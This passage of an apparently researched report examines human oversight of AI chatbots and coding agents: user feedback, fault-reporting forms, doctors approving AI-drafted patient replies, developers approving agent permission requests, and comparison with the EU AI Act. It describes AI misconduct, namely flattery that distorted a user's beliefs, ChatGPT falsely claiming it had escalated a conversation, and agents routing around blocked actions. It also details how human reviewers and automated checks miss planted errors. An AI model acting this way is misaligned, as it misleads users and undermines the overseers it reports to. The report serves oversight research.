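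Users who praise a chatbot are an odd group to learn from, and their praise can mean different things on different products. Lambert has long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up, since frustration is an obvious motive for a thumbs-down. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts behind positive remarks were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised the model for answering inappropriate requests. In one of their two datasets, from a site where people compare models, many of the users who gave praise were trying to coax the model into harmful tasks. In the other, from a free chatbot that people used for everyday work, praise tended to follow clear and demanding requests.

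Liu and colleagues also used the content of complaints to train a model. This helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones, and they concluded that feedback is a noisy signal.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute that conclusion. They took good answers to 500 difficult questions and had a model plant errors in them. In one example, the model removed a condition from a database command, so that the command would delete every user instead of only the inactive ones. That model and a smaller one then tried to improve the faulty answers, with and without feedback. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 examples of criticism from real conversations.

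| Share of problems resolved | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped in every case. The planted-error test somewhat overstates the benefit, because the model that planted each error also wrote the feedback, so the feedback was always correct. The real conversations better reflect what people write, but their results are less reliable. Another model judged whether each revision had solved the problem, and on real conversations its judgments agreed only weakly with a human's.

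For oversight, the more important result is that an automated grader often failed to recognize a corrected answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the real cases in which only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem, and asked a strong model which revision was better. It chose the corrected answer in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. If a grader misses faults that a model cannot correct by itself, operators who rely on one, as some of the Microsoft teams did, most need users' complaints when the grader finds no problem.

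Not every complaint identifies a fault, though. A model that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used to sort the criticism classified only 47.9% of it as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it isn't vegan, the request is reasonable, but the first answer was not wrong. An operator who trained a chatbot on every such remark might make it give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta.

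### Channels for reporting faults

A formal report requires more detail than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and is supposed to reach someone who can act on it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting channels run by AI companies, cybersecurity bodies and public databases of AI incidents. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three channels allowed anonymous reports. Even experienced researchers often did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which channel to use for a particular fault.

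Many channels also exclude the kind of fault that Brooks found. The Anthropic and Google forms in the comparison accepted only vulnerabilities, a term from computer security. OpenAI had one form for vulnerabilities and another for harmful content. A month of flattery is hard to report on either form because no single message may break a rule.

The forms often fail to collect what a developer needs to find the cause. Engineers want to know the model's version, which was crucial in the April episode, as well as how the user reached the model and where the user was. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

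Longpre and colleagues propose FLARE-AI, a shared form for reporting faults, designed after consulting 49 experts. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the fault has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are compulsory. The reporter can send one standard report to several companies, security agencies and incident databases, or download it instead. For child sexual abuse material, the form directs people to the proper authorities, because submitting evidence of it can itself be illegal.

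Brooks would have answered yes to the first question and could have sent his report to an incident database as well as to OpenAI, which might have put some outside pressure on the company. But he would have had to know that the form existed, and its designers tested it mainly with security researchers, who report faults for a living. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. A better form also doesn't ensure that the recipient reads the report, and Brooks had already sent OpenAI a clear account.

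In the EU, people can also complain to a regulator under Article 85 of the AI Act. In the United States, *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that the Federal Trade Commission had received seven complaints alleging that chatbots had caused or amplified delusions and paranoia. If even one in a thousand of the 560,000 people in OpenAI's weekly estimate had grounds to complain, that would be 560 people, so seven complaints would be a poor measure of the size of the problem.

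### Which faults users report

User feedback can reveal some rare faults with far less reading by staff than random checks require. Suppose the housing office's bot holds 100,000 conversations a day and sends one tenant in 10,000 to the closed branch. If 4% of the ten tenants affected each day comment, the office receives about three comments a week. Staff who read conversations at random would have to read 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Someone still has to recognize that the three comments describe the same fault, and the 96% of affected tenants who don't comment get no help from user feedback unless the office contacts them afterwards.

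The calculation works because anyone would notice a locked door. A tenant given the outdated deadline for deposits notices nothing wrong at first and might even give the answer a thumbs-up for being quick and clear. An operator therefore cannot conclude that the legal deadlines are right because they draw fewer complaints than slow replies do.

Users rate some faulty answers higher than good ones. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to analyse 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe distortion of beliefs was possible in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these distortions received a thumbs-up more often than average.

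The software rated the potential for harm, and some of these users may have sincerely wanted Claude to decide for them. Others regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted. They later wrote things like "it wasn't me" and wished they had trusted their own intuition. They might have rated the draft highly at first and badly a week later, so an operator could learn more by asking some users again after they have acted on an answer.

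User ratings are least likely to reveal harm to other people, because they come from the person who used the product. One of the seven complaints to the Federal Trade Commission came from a mother whose son had suffered a "delusional breakdown" after ChatGPT told him to stop taking his medication and stop listening to his parents. She could see the damage when he perhaps could not, but she had no conversation of her own to rate. A tenant who gets the housing bot to write a fraudulent letter in the office's name will be pleased with the result, and the landlord who receives the letter cannot rate it. The office will hear from him only if it accepts reports from people who have never used the bot.

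## Approval by a person before an output takes effect

Under prior approval, a person must accept an output before it takes effect. If a clerk at the housing office checked every letter the bot drafted, she could correct a wrong deadline before any tenant saw it. A complaint reaches the operator after the user has read the answer and perhaps acted on it.

Researchers have measured how often reviewers notice mistakes by giving them outputs with known errors. In these tests, doctors who approve AI-drafted messages and people who approve the actions of AI coding agents both let most of the errors through.

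### From a patient's message to a reply

Many clinics let patients write to their doctor through a portal, a secure website or app linked to the medical record. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help answer these messages, often inside record-keeping software such as Epic's.

Suppose a patient writes that her calf has been swollen and sore since a long flight.

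1. The software passes her message to a language model with the hospital's instructions and, in some systems, recent notes from her record.
2. The model drafts a reply.
3. Her doctor opens the message and sees the draft. He can send it as it is, edit it, or ignore it and write his own.
4. The patient receives a reply only after the doctor presses Send.

The doctor is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. A swollen calf after a flight can be a sign of a blood clot, and if the draft recommends rest and an appointment next week, the doctor is the only person who can stop the draft.

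### Four errors in eighteen drafts

Biro and colleagues tested this gate in a simulation that they published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the design. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each handled 18 patient messages that came with AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained errors:

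- a misspelled medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only five caught the one about the child. On average, a doctor missed the errors in about two thirds of the four faulty drafts, though one doctor corrected all four.

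Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least four of the 20 doctors must have edited each draft but left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as proof of careful review would have wrongly counted these as careful reviews.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% (15 doctors) considered the drafts safe to use. At least 14 of those 15 had approved a faulty message.

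The study was small and used simulated patients. A doctor may take more care over a child she knows, and she would remember things about him that a simulated record leaves out. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, so the doctors had more reason to be suspicious than they would with a product that rarely fails. Every message came with a draft, so it is also unclear whether the same doctors would have missed the blood clot less often if they had written the reply themselves.

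### What happens in live use

Doctors in real clinics seem to treat the drafts differently. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025, most of them simulations. In the live pilots, doctors used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. The drafts were longer than doctors' own replies, and measured time savings were inconsistent, although many doctors felt less burdened.

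A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations suggests why the drafts need so much editing. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that the drafts often missed the clinical context and could add work, and that Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, said AI can sound like a doctor without thinking like one.

Heavy editing is a better sign than sending drafts untouched, but it doesn't show what share of errors doctors catch. A doctor may shorten a draft, add the patient's first name and still overlook the outdated vaccine advice, as some doctors in the simulation evidently did. Low use of the drafts may protect patients more than editing does, because a doctor who ignores a draft has to think about the message from the beginning.

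That protection could also be temporary. The live pilots mostly used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. If newer models' drafts need fewer obvious corrections, doctors will have less reason to distrust them, and live use may become more like the simulation.

### Why reviewers miss errors

These drafts read well, so doctors don't get the warning that bad writing would give them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a comparison by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 healthcare workers judged ten replies by doctors and ten by GPT-3.5, an even older model. The model's replies scored significantly higher for empathy and readability but did not differ significantly in accuracy. A reviewer therefore can't tell from a reply's warmth and clarity whether its medical advice is right.

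Biro and colleagues suspected that the good drafts also made the doctors less vigilant. Most of the 18 drafts were fine, and people monitor a system less closely the more reliable it seems, which is one source of automation bias. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that anchoring is another source, since people are more likely to agree with a machine's answer if they see it before forming their own. The usual workflow shows the draft as soon as the doctor opens the message.

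Doctors also have little time to check drafts. In a study at New York University, they replied about 20 seconds, or 7%, faster with AI drafts, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. Those figures imply that a reply takes a little under five minutes. Opening the patient's record to check one dose could easily take 20 seconds, so a doctor who checks properly may save no time.

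Even a reviewer with enough time needs something to check the draft against. A misspelled medicine name is visible in the draft itself. The reply about the child's stomach bug might have been good advice for that illness, but it was dangerous because of a diagnosis it never mentioned. To catch that, the doctor has to read the patient's message as if there were no draft.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows where this kind of checking fails. In the study, 36 people completed six short Python programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The instructions had warned that those checks covered only basic functions, but participants found and repaired the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

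In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking of their own, but often their checks could not have exposed the fault. For example, one program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the bill should come to zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it.

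Participants were also poor judges of their own success. In 34 of the 43 failures with a valid confidence rating, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an operator can't find weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

### How many errors get through

The number of faulty messages that patients receive depends on both the model and the reviewer:

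*faulty messages sent = drafts × error rate × (1 − detection rate)*

Suppose a hospital group's doctors approve 10,000 drafts a month. The error rates below are invented, but the detection rate of one third roughly matches the simulation.

| Error rate | Detection rate | Faulty drafts | Corrected | Sent to patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1/3 | 500 | 167 | 333 |
| 5% | 2/3 | 500 | 333 | 167 |
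| 1% | 1/3 | 100 | 33 | 67 |
| 1% | 1/10 | 100 | 10 | 90 |

In the last row, the model has improved and the doctors have become less alert because errors are rare. Patients are still much better off than in the first row. Even if the doctors stopped checking, the better model would cause 100 faulty messages instead of 333. This comparison assumes that the errors are equally serious, but a better model may get rid of the spelling mistakes first and leave the missed diagnoses.

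Approval becomes less worthwhile as errors get rarer. If checking a draft takes a minute, checking 10,000 drafts takes about 167 hours. In the first row, the doctors correct one error per hour of checking, and in the last row they correct one every 17 hours. A hospital may decide that preventing a death is worth 17 hours of a doctor's time, but it will struggle to keep anyone attentive for that long.

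### Agents that ask permission

Programmers who use coding agents are in a similar position. A coding agent is an LLM that can edit files and run commands on the user's computer, and it asks for permission before some actions. Unlike the doctor, who sees the whole message she is approving, the programmer sees a command but not necessarily everything it will affect.

A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains. This example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request contained too little information for them to decide (some reports involved both).

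Two surveys from autumn 2026 asked programmers how they handle these requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 practitioners and a later survey of 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. About three quarters said they check more closely when the agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading every request defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

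Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that those who carefully reviewed the code an agent wrote were not significantly more careful about approving its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers. A user who reads every line of the finished program may therefore still have let the agent open a file of passwords, which leaves no trace in the code.

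Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. This is a reason to doubt that the awareness of automation bias that Article 14 requires is enough. Awareness probably doesn't make people careless, though, and heavier users may differ in ways the survey did not measure.

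Both surveys rely on what people say about themselves. Anthropic tested behaviour directly before it changed how its coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the results. The company hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

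The testers worked on a practice project, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own database is at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most manual approvals with an automated check. Even so, a real user would have to be several times as alert as these testers to catch half of such commands.

In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show how carefully they review, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve them too. The settings people choose are more informative. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer directly.

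Some of this is a deliberate change of method, from approving each action in advance to interrupting the agent as it works. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

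A switch needs somebody watching, and the evidence on whether people watch is mixed. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025, 12 of them at one company. These developers rarely monitored agents in real time. Many had split the work into small tasks that finished quickly, which made watching less important. Afterwards, the developers relied on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent had followed its plan or that code was correct if it passed its tests. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* who trusted the automatic checks also assumed that code that passed was correct, but the checks had missed the defect.

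### Fewer requests

If people stop reading after the fiftieth request, one remedy is to ask them less often and about bigger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people engage when the question is worth their time. It doesn't prove that they catch more dangers, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another design.

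Reducing the number of approval requests also has a limited effect by itself. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few requests. The requests that remain have to be easier to judge.

An automated check can decide which actions need a person's approval. Anthropic's check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it allowed, about 5%, so a tired human reviewer is a weak backup for it. Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the check alone.

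These results favour automated checks, but Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same experiment, and a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In practice, the agent often finds another way to proceed after a block. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Users could also write rules in advance. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some relied on a model to review actions, and others wrote their own policies. The policies blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants who wrote policies mostly chose "ask", so they still had to decide when the agent was about to act, and they then explicitly approved most of the overreach.

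Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as evidence of a lasting preference. A user who has clicked "yes" 40 times may want the agent to have that permission, or she may be tired. If the software offers to stop asking at that point, a tired user could grant a permanent permission she doesn't want.

### Planted errors

An operator can plant known errors in the queue and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Airport security does something similar by showing screeners images of weapons that are not in the bag. The operator can then estimate what share of errors reviewers catch, which it otherwise doesn't know. If a hospital planted 100 errors and its doctors caught 33, the true share would probably be between about 25% and 43%.

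Feedback may also make people more careful. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks. Participants had repaired 27.8% of the hidden defects in that round, and they repaired 51.4% in the next. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Participants were no more likely to check the code in the second round, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. One participant said the feedback had made him suspect "a trap in the questions".

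Suspicion after an obvious failure seems to wear off quickly. Participants repaired 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came straight after an obvious failure, but one of 11 when the agent completed a task correctly in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the effect is real, an annual test would do little, and an operator would have to plant errors regularly.

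The errors also have to be harmless if nobody catches them. Anthropic changed only the text of the request, so approving it never ran the dangerous command. A hospital would need software that intercepts the reply and sends the patient a correct one. That software could fail too, so using invented patients might be safer.

### Better evidence and more time

Reviewers may do better if they can see what they are approving. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line records of changes to a file) were less likely to approve four types of risky action, including destructive commands. This is a correlation, and careful people may simply be more inclined to inspect diffs. But it is consistent with the complaint in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that approval requests show commands and not their effects. "This will delete 312 files, and there is no backup"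 would be much easier to judge than a line of code.

A draft to a patient could likewise show the passages from her record that support each statement, so the doctor could quickly check a dose. This would help less for the child with ketoacidosis, because a diagnosis missing from the draft has no supporting passage to show. To help the doctor notice such an omission, the software could show the patient's symptoms and any warning signs separately, before the draft.

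The reviewer should check an output against the record or the file itself, not only against the agent's explanation, which is also generated text. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent's explanation of its own actions is wrong about 10% of the time but still sounds very confident.

Requiring more time for review may not help people catch more defects. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not, but some of the extra time went into repairing the defects they found. If the doctor had to wait 30 seconds before the Send button worked, they might spend that time looking at something else.

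Having the doctor write down the most likely diagnosis before the draft appears would probably help more. This directly counters anchoring, but it takes up much of the time that the draft was supposed to save. A clinic could limit the requirement to messages that mention certain symptoms, such as chest pain or a swollen leg.

Reviewers still need knowledge of their own. Advanced programmers resolved 57.1% of the hidden defects and beginners 16.7%, though the groups had only seven and six people. People who had used AI agents more did no better. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that reviewers may lose their skills if AI does all the routine work, and recommends rotating people between roles and giving them practice without AI. A doctor, for example, could answer some messages each week without AI drafts.

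### What approval can prevent

Despite these failures, the doctors in the simulation caught about a third of the faulty drafts, which in a real clinic would have kept the bad advice from reaching those patients. A reviewer reading the log the next morning would have more time and no draft to approve, so they might recognise the child's ketoacidosis more reliably, but they could still be too late to help.

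In the coverage formula, a gate reaches every output in time. A doctor who spots an error can also correct it immediately, without persuading a manager or finding the user. Coverage is therefore the share of faults that the reviewer recognises, as long as nobody switches the gate off. Many people who use coding agents do switch it off, so coverage there is lower than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test would suggest.

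This advantage matters most when nobody can undo the action. One programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues relies on backups and version control to recover from an agent's mistakes. For changes these cover, stopping the agent late may be good enough. If a deletion is justified, he prefers to do it himself. Similarly, despite having its own automated check, Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers are using.

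## How the layers compare with one another and with the Act

The table lists the layers from the cases side by side. Its figures come from different products and different kinds of fault, so they show roughly what each layer can do but can't be used to rank the layers.

| Layer | When it acts | Share of traffic it reaches | Tends to catch | Tends to miss | Speed in the cases | What people can stop |
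|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Before the exchange | All | Nothing, but it makes foreseen faults rarer | Faults its author did not foresee, or wrote into it | Edits apply from the next conversation; xAI took 16 hours to stop Grok's replies | The whole product, if they control it |
| Topic limits and filters | Before the user sees the answer | All, unless a route bypasses them | Off-topic answers, abusive requests | Wrong answers on permitted topics | Seconds | Single answers, through rules set earlier |
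| Review of flagged conversations | Afterwards | Only what software flags | Threats and other listed abuse | Wrong facts, harm that has no category | OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account but never referred it | A user's account |
| Reading of unflagged conversations | Afterwards | A small sample for people; a million conversations in one run of Clio | Recurring faults that nobody listed | Rare faults, errors the reader can't recognise | 72 days for the false police tip, in a test log | Nothing directly |
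| Ratings and complaints | Afterwards | Just under 4% of conversations in one collection | Faults the user notices | Flattery, plausible errors, harm to others | Two days to an emergency fix in April 2025; none for Allan Brooks | Users can only leave; managers can withdraw a version |
| Prior approval | Before the output takes effect | All, unless someone switches it off | Some visible errors; doctors caught about a third of the faulty drafts | Omissions, hidden effects of a command | Immediate | One output or action |

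The people who can stop a product often don't see what is wrong with it. An xAI engineer could stop Grok's whole account from posting on X, but the prompt file doesn't show how Grok is replying. A Project Lily contractor reads real answers all day but can only give a bad one a low rating. With prior approval, the same person sees the output and can stop it, but only one output at a time.

### Faults that several layers miss together

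If each of the six layers caught 30% of all faulty answers and their misses were unrelated, together they would miss only about 12% (0.7⁶).

Now suppose that half the faults are obvious and half are hidden, and each layer catches 60% of the obvious ones and none of the hidden ones. Each layer still catches 30% overall, so its published figure would be the same. But together the six layers would miss just over 50% of faults, because they would catch nearly all the obvious ones and none of the hidden ones.

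Plausible errors that please the user, such as the housing bot's outdated deadline, are among the errors that stay hidden. A clerk who approves each answer would catch the outdated deadline only if she knew the new law. If she had learned the rules from the same guidance as the bot, she would confidently approve the mistake.

Harm that builds slowly over a long conversation gets through for another reason. Most layers examine too small a piece of the conversation, such as one reply or one exchange out of the million words between Brooks and ChatGPT.

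Another layer of the same kind would do little about either fault. Addressing them requires comparing the conversation with information from outside it. The housing office could keep a list of current legal deadlines and have software check every deadline the bot gives against it. For Brooks, a clock would have been enough to raise a question. In one complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, the user's mother provided the outside information.

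### Article 14(4), one ability at a time

Article 14 did not apply to any of these products when the cases happened, so this report uses it only as a standard for comparison. The standard is demanding because paragraph 4 concerns what a particular person is able to do, and an operator can own many tools without giving anyone that ability.

Point (a) is about understanding the system's capacities and limits and monitoring it for anomalies. Expert scoring does part of this for the developers of GOV.UK Chat, and Clio does part of it for the developers of Claude. The doctors in the simulation had to approve drafts without knowing how often the drafts were wrong, so a company may have this knowledge without it reaching the person who approves the output.

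*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that the list in paragraph 4 includes understanding the system's output but not its input, which can matter just as much. The cases support this. GOV.UK Chat's answer about the winter fuel payment was unreliable because the question didn't mention any other income, and a doctor could recognise the child's ketoacidosis only from the patient's message.

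No layer reliably makes people aware of automation bias, which is point (b) in the Act's list. GOV.UK Chat's warnings were a serious attempt but did not get through to everyone. Sterz and colleagues think the point is an odd one to include, since it singles out one bias and leaves out exhaustion, motivation and many other factors. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, the seller of a drafting tool can warn the doctor against trusting it too much, but the clinic decides how many messages she must answer in an hour.

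Links to sources and line-by-line records of what a coding agent changed partly support point (c), correct interpretation. Interpretation is harder with general chatbots because a fluent sentence seems to need none, whereas a recruiter who sees a score of 72 will ask what it measures. When ChatGPT told Brooks that it had escalated his conversation, he had to work out whether it had done so or had just produced likely-sounding text, and nothing in the product helped him.

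Prior approval fully provides the power in point (d), to disregard, override or reverse an output, for every output that passes through it. A chatbot's user can also disregard an answer. But *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg notes that the Act does not require private end-users to carry out oversight. An operator that relies on the user's scepticism has therefore not assigned oversight to anyone who counts as an overseer under the Act.

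xAI and OpenAI both had the stop function in point (e), in the hands of staff who ran the product. The difficult words are "safe state". The seminar's working group on recruitment listed the meaning of a safe state, in systems that don't operate in real time, among the open challenges. For an account posting antisemitic replies, silence is safe. For someone who has just told ChatGPT about a suicide plan, sudden silence could be dangerous, so a safe stop would have to include a crisis line or a person.

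A product is also harder to stop when it acts by itself. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks might not work for AI agents, especially in novel situations. Switching off an agent after it has emailed 300 tenants would not recall the emails.

### Oversight, monitoring or design

One could argue that most of these layers should not be compared with Article 14. On this view, log review and user reports belong with post-market monitoring under Article 72, while system prompts and topic limits are safeguards that the operator sets in advance. A chatbot company could then run five layers and do almost nothing that qualifies as oversight under Article 14.

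Lauber-Rönsberg's reading of the Act supports the objection. She lists many ways of involving people, including design decisions, sample checks and review after a complaint, and concludes that Articles 14 and 26 cover only some of them. Those articles require oversight during use by someone able to intervene. Sterz and colleagues likewise treat monitoring a system's performance and making engineering decisions as tasks separate from oversight.

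Gaube and colleagues define oversight more broadly and distinguish three types. Real-time oversight covers single outputs. In systemic oversight, developers study aggregate behaviour and redesign or retrain the system. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. Under this definition, Clio and Project Lily are systemic oversight tools. These categories are a sensible way to organise a company's work, but they do not determine what the Act requires.

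Article 14(1) requires oversight during the period in which the system is in use. A chatbot may be in use for years, so reviewing Monday's conversations on Tuesday falls within that period. Article 14(4)(d), which covers overriding or reversing the system's output, is harder to satisfy this way because a reviewer on Tuesday can't always undo the effects of what a user read on Monday. A phone call the next day can correct a false deadline in time, but it would be too late to correct wrong advice about a gas leak.

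Log review can work as Article 14 oversight for harms that develop slowly if reviewers are allowed to contact users; otherwise it is only monitoring. Review of flagged accounts comes closer to oversight because a ban takes effect while the person is still using the product, but a ban controls only future access and doesn't change earlier answers.

User reports fit Article 72 much better, because they are data about performance. They can still lead to real oversight if they reach someone with the power to act. Users' reactions to the flattering ChatGPT did so in April 2025, but Brooks's complaint did not.

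Motahhare Eslami, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gives users a larger role. At the same seminar she described "everyday oversight", in which people investigate and publicise algorithmic faults, often finding harms that formal audits miss. She also presented WeAudit, a platform to support this work. The users who noticed that Grok kept bringing up South Africa fit her description, although they could only embarrass xAI.

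The objection is mostly right about prompts and topic limits. A filter that runs with nobody watching would fit the Act's separate requirement for risk management better than Article 14. But while a system prompt is usually a safeguard set in advance, staff can also use it to intervene in a running product, as OpenAI did on 27 April 2025 when it made an emergency prompt edit after staff had seen a fault.

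### Where practice goes beyond the Act

OpenAI's referrals to the police and alerts to parents go beyond what Article 14 would require of a high-risk system, because they deal with the user rather than the product. Anthropic's search of its own test transcripts went beyond the Act's monitoring duty, which concerns products on the market.

Doing more than the Act requires does not always benefit the people affected. Referrals fall outside Article 14, so even if ChatGPT were high-risk, Article 26 would not guarantee that the staff who make them have the necessary competence and training. A novelist whom OpenAI wrongly reported would have to rely on other laws, such as data protection law.

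The seminar's recruitment group also suggested that chatbots for coaching and psychotherapy may need a control room where trained staff can watch conversations with patients and step in. It saw parents as possible overseers of AI that children use. OpenAI's alerts give parents a limited version of that role, because they receive a warning without the conversation and cannot correct an answer. A control room would give staff the powers in points (d) and (e) while they could still help the patient. It would also let strangers watch therapy sessions, a privacy problem that Gaube and colleagues raise for healthcare.

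### Whether people can do the job

The cases contain so many failures that one might doubt human oversight altogether. Sterz and colleagues answer that it depends on whether the overseer meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can change what happens. The OpenAI employees who wanted to call the police lacked this.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough to recognise the risk and the remedy. A programmer who sees only "python3 setup.py" doesn't know what she is approving.
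- Self-control: she can decide and follow through, which includes staying attentive. Anthropic's testers blocked even fewer dangerous commands late in a session than at the start.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk. Someone who supervises a coding agent also wants to finish the program, and the two aims conflict.

They argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has the right intentions. On this view, if a hospital gives a doctor no time to open the record, she lacks the access that would make her fully responsible for the error, and the hospital should not be able to use her signature to avoid blame. Gaube and colleagues also describe the danger of making overseers scapegoats.

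The conditions are useful for diagnosing a failure afterwards. They are less helpful beforehand, because overseers need only "sufficient" power and knowledge, and what counts as sufficient varies by use. Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness as necessary for a definition that covers both factory robots and university admissions. But a vendor could claim that its reviewers know enough, and no one could refute that from the definition alone.

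Ben Green doubts that ordinary overseers can meet such conditions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveys 41 policies and argues that people are unable to perform the oversight functions these policies assign to them. He also argues that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, with public review before adoption.

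A 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, shows the first problem. Participants judged pretrial cases with or without an algorithmic risk score. The score did not make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions. Workload makes the problem worse. In a comment about Gmail account bans, quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green noted that overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

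GOV.UK Chat is an example of the second problem. Its transparency record has the heading "Human review", so a reader may assume that an official checks the answers.

Green's critics can reply that people sometimes catch errors and that better design helps. Sterz and colleagues cite a method in which the machine produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set has only one answer, the machine uses it without human input. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, this method made joint decisions more accurate than letting the person choose from all possible answers. The method suits sorting support requests better than checking a letter, where the possible answers don't form a short list.

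In the Tumbler Ridge case, several employees recognised the danger, but managers made the decision using a narrow test. The case therefore also counts against a blanket claim that people can't recognise danger. It fits Green's remedy better than his diagnosis, since public scrutiny of the test might have exposed its weakness earlier.

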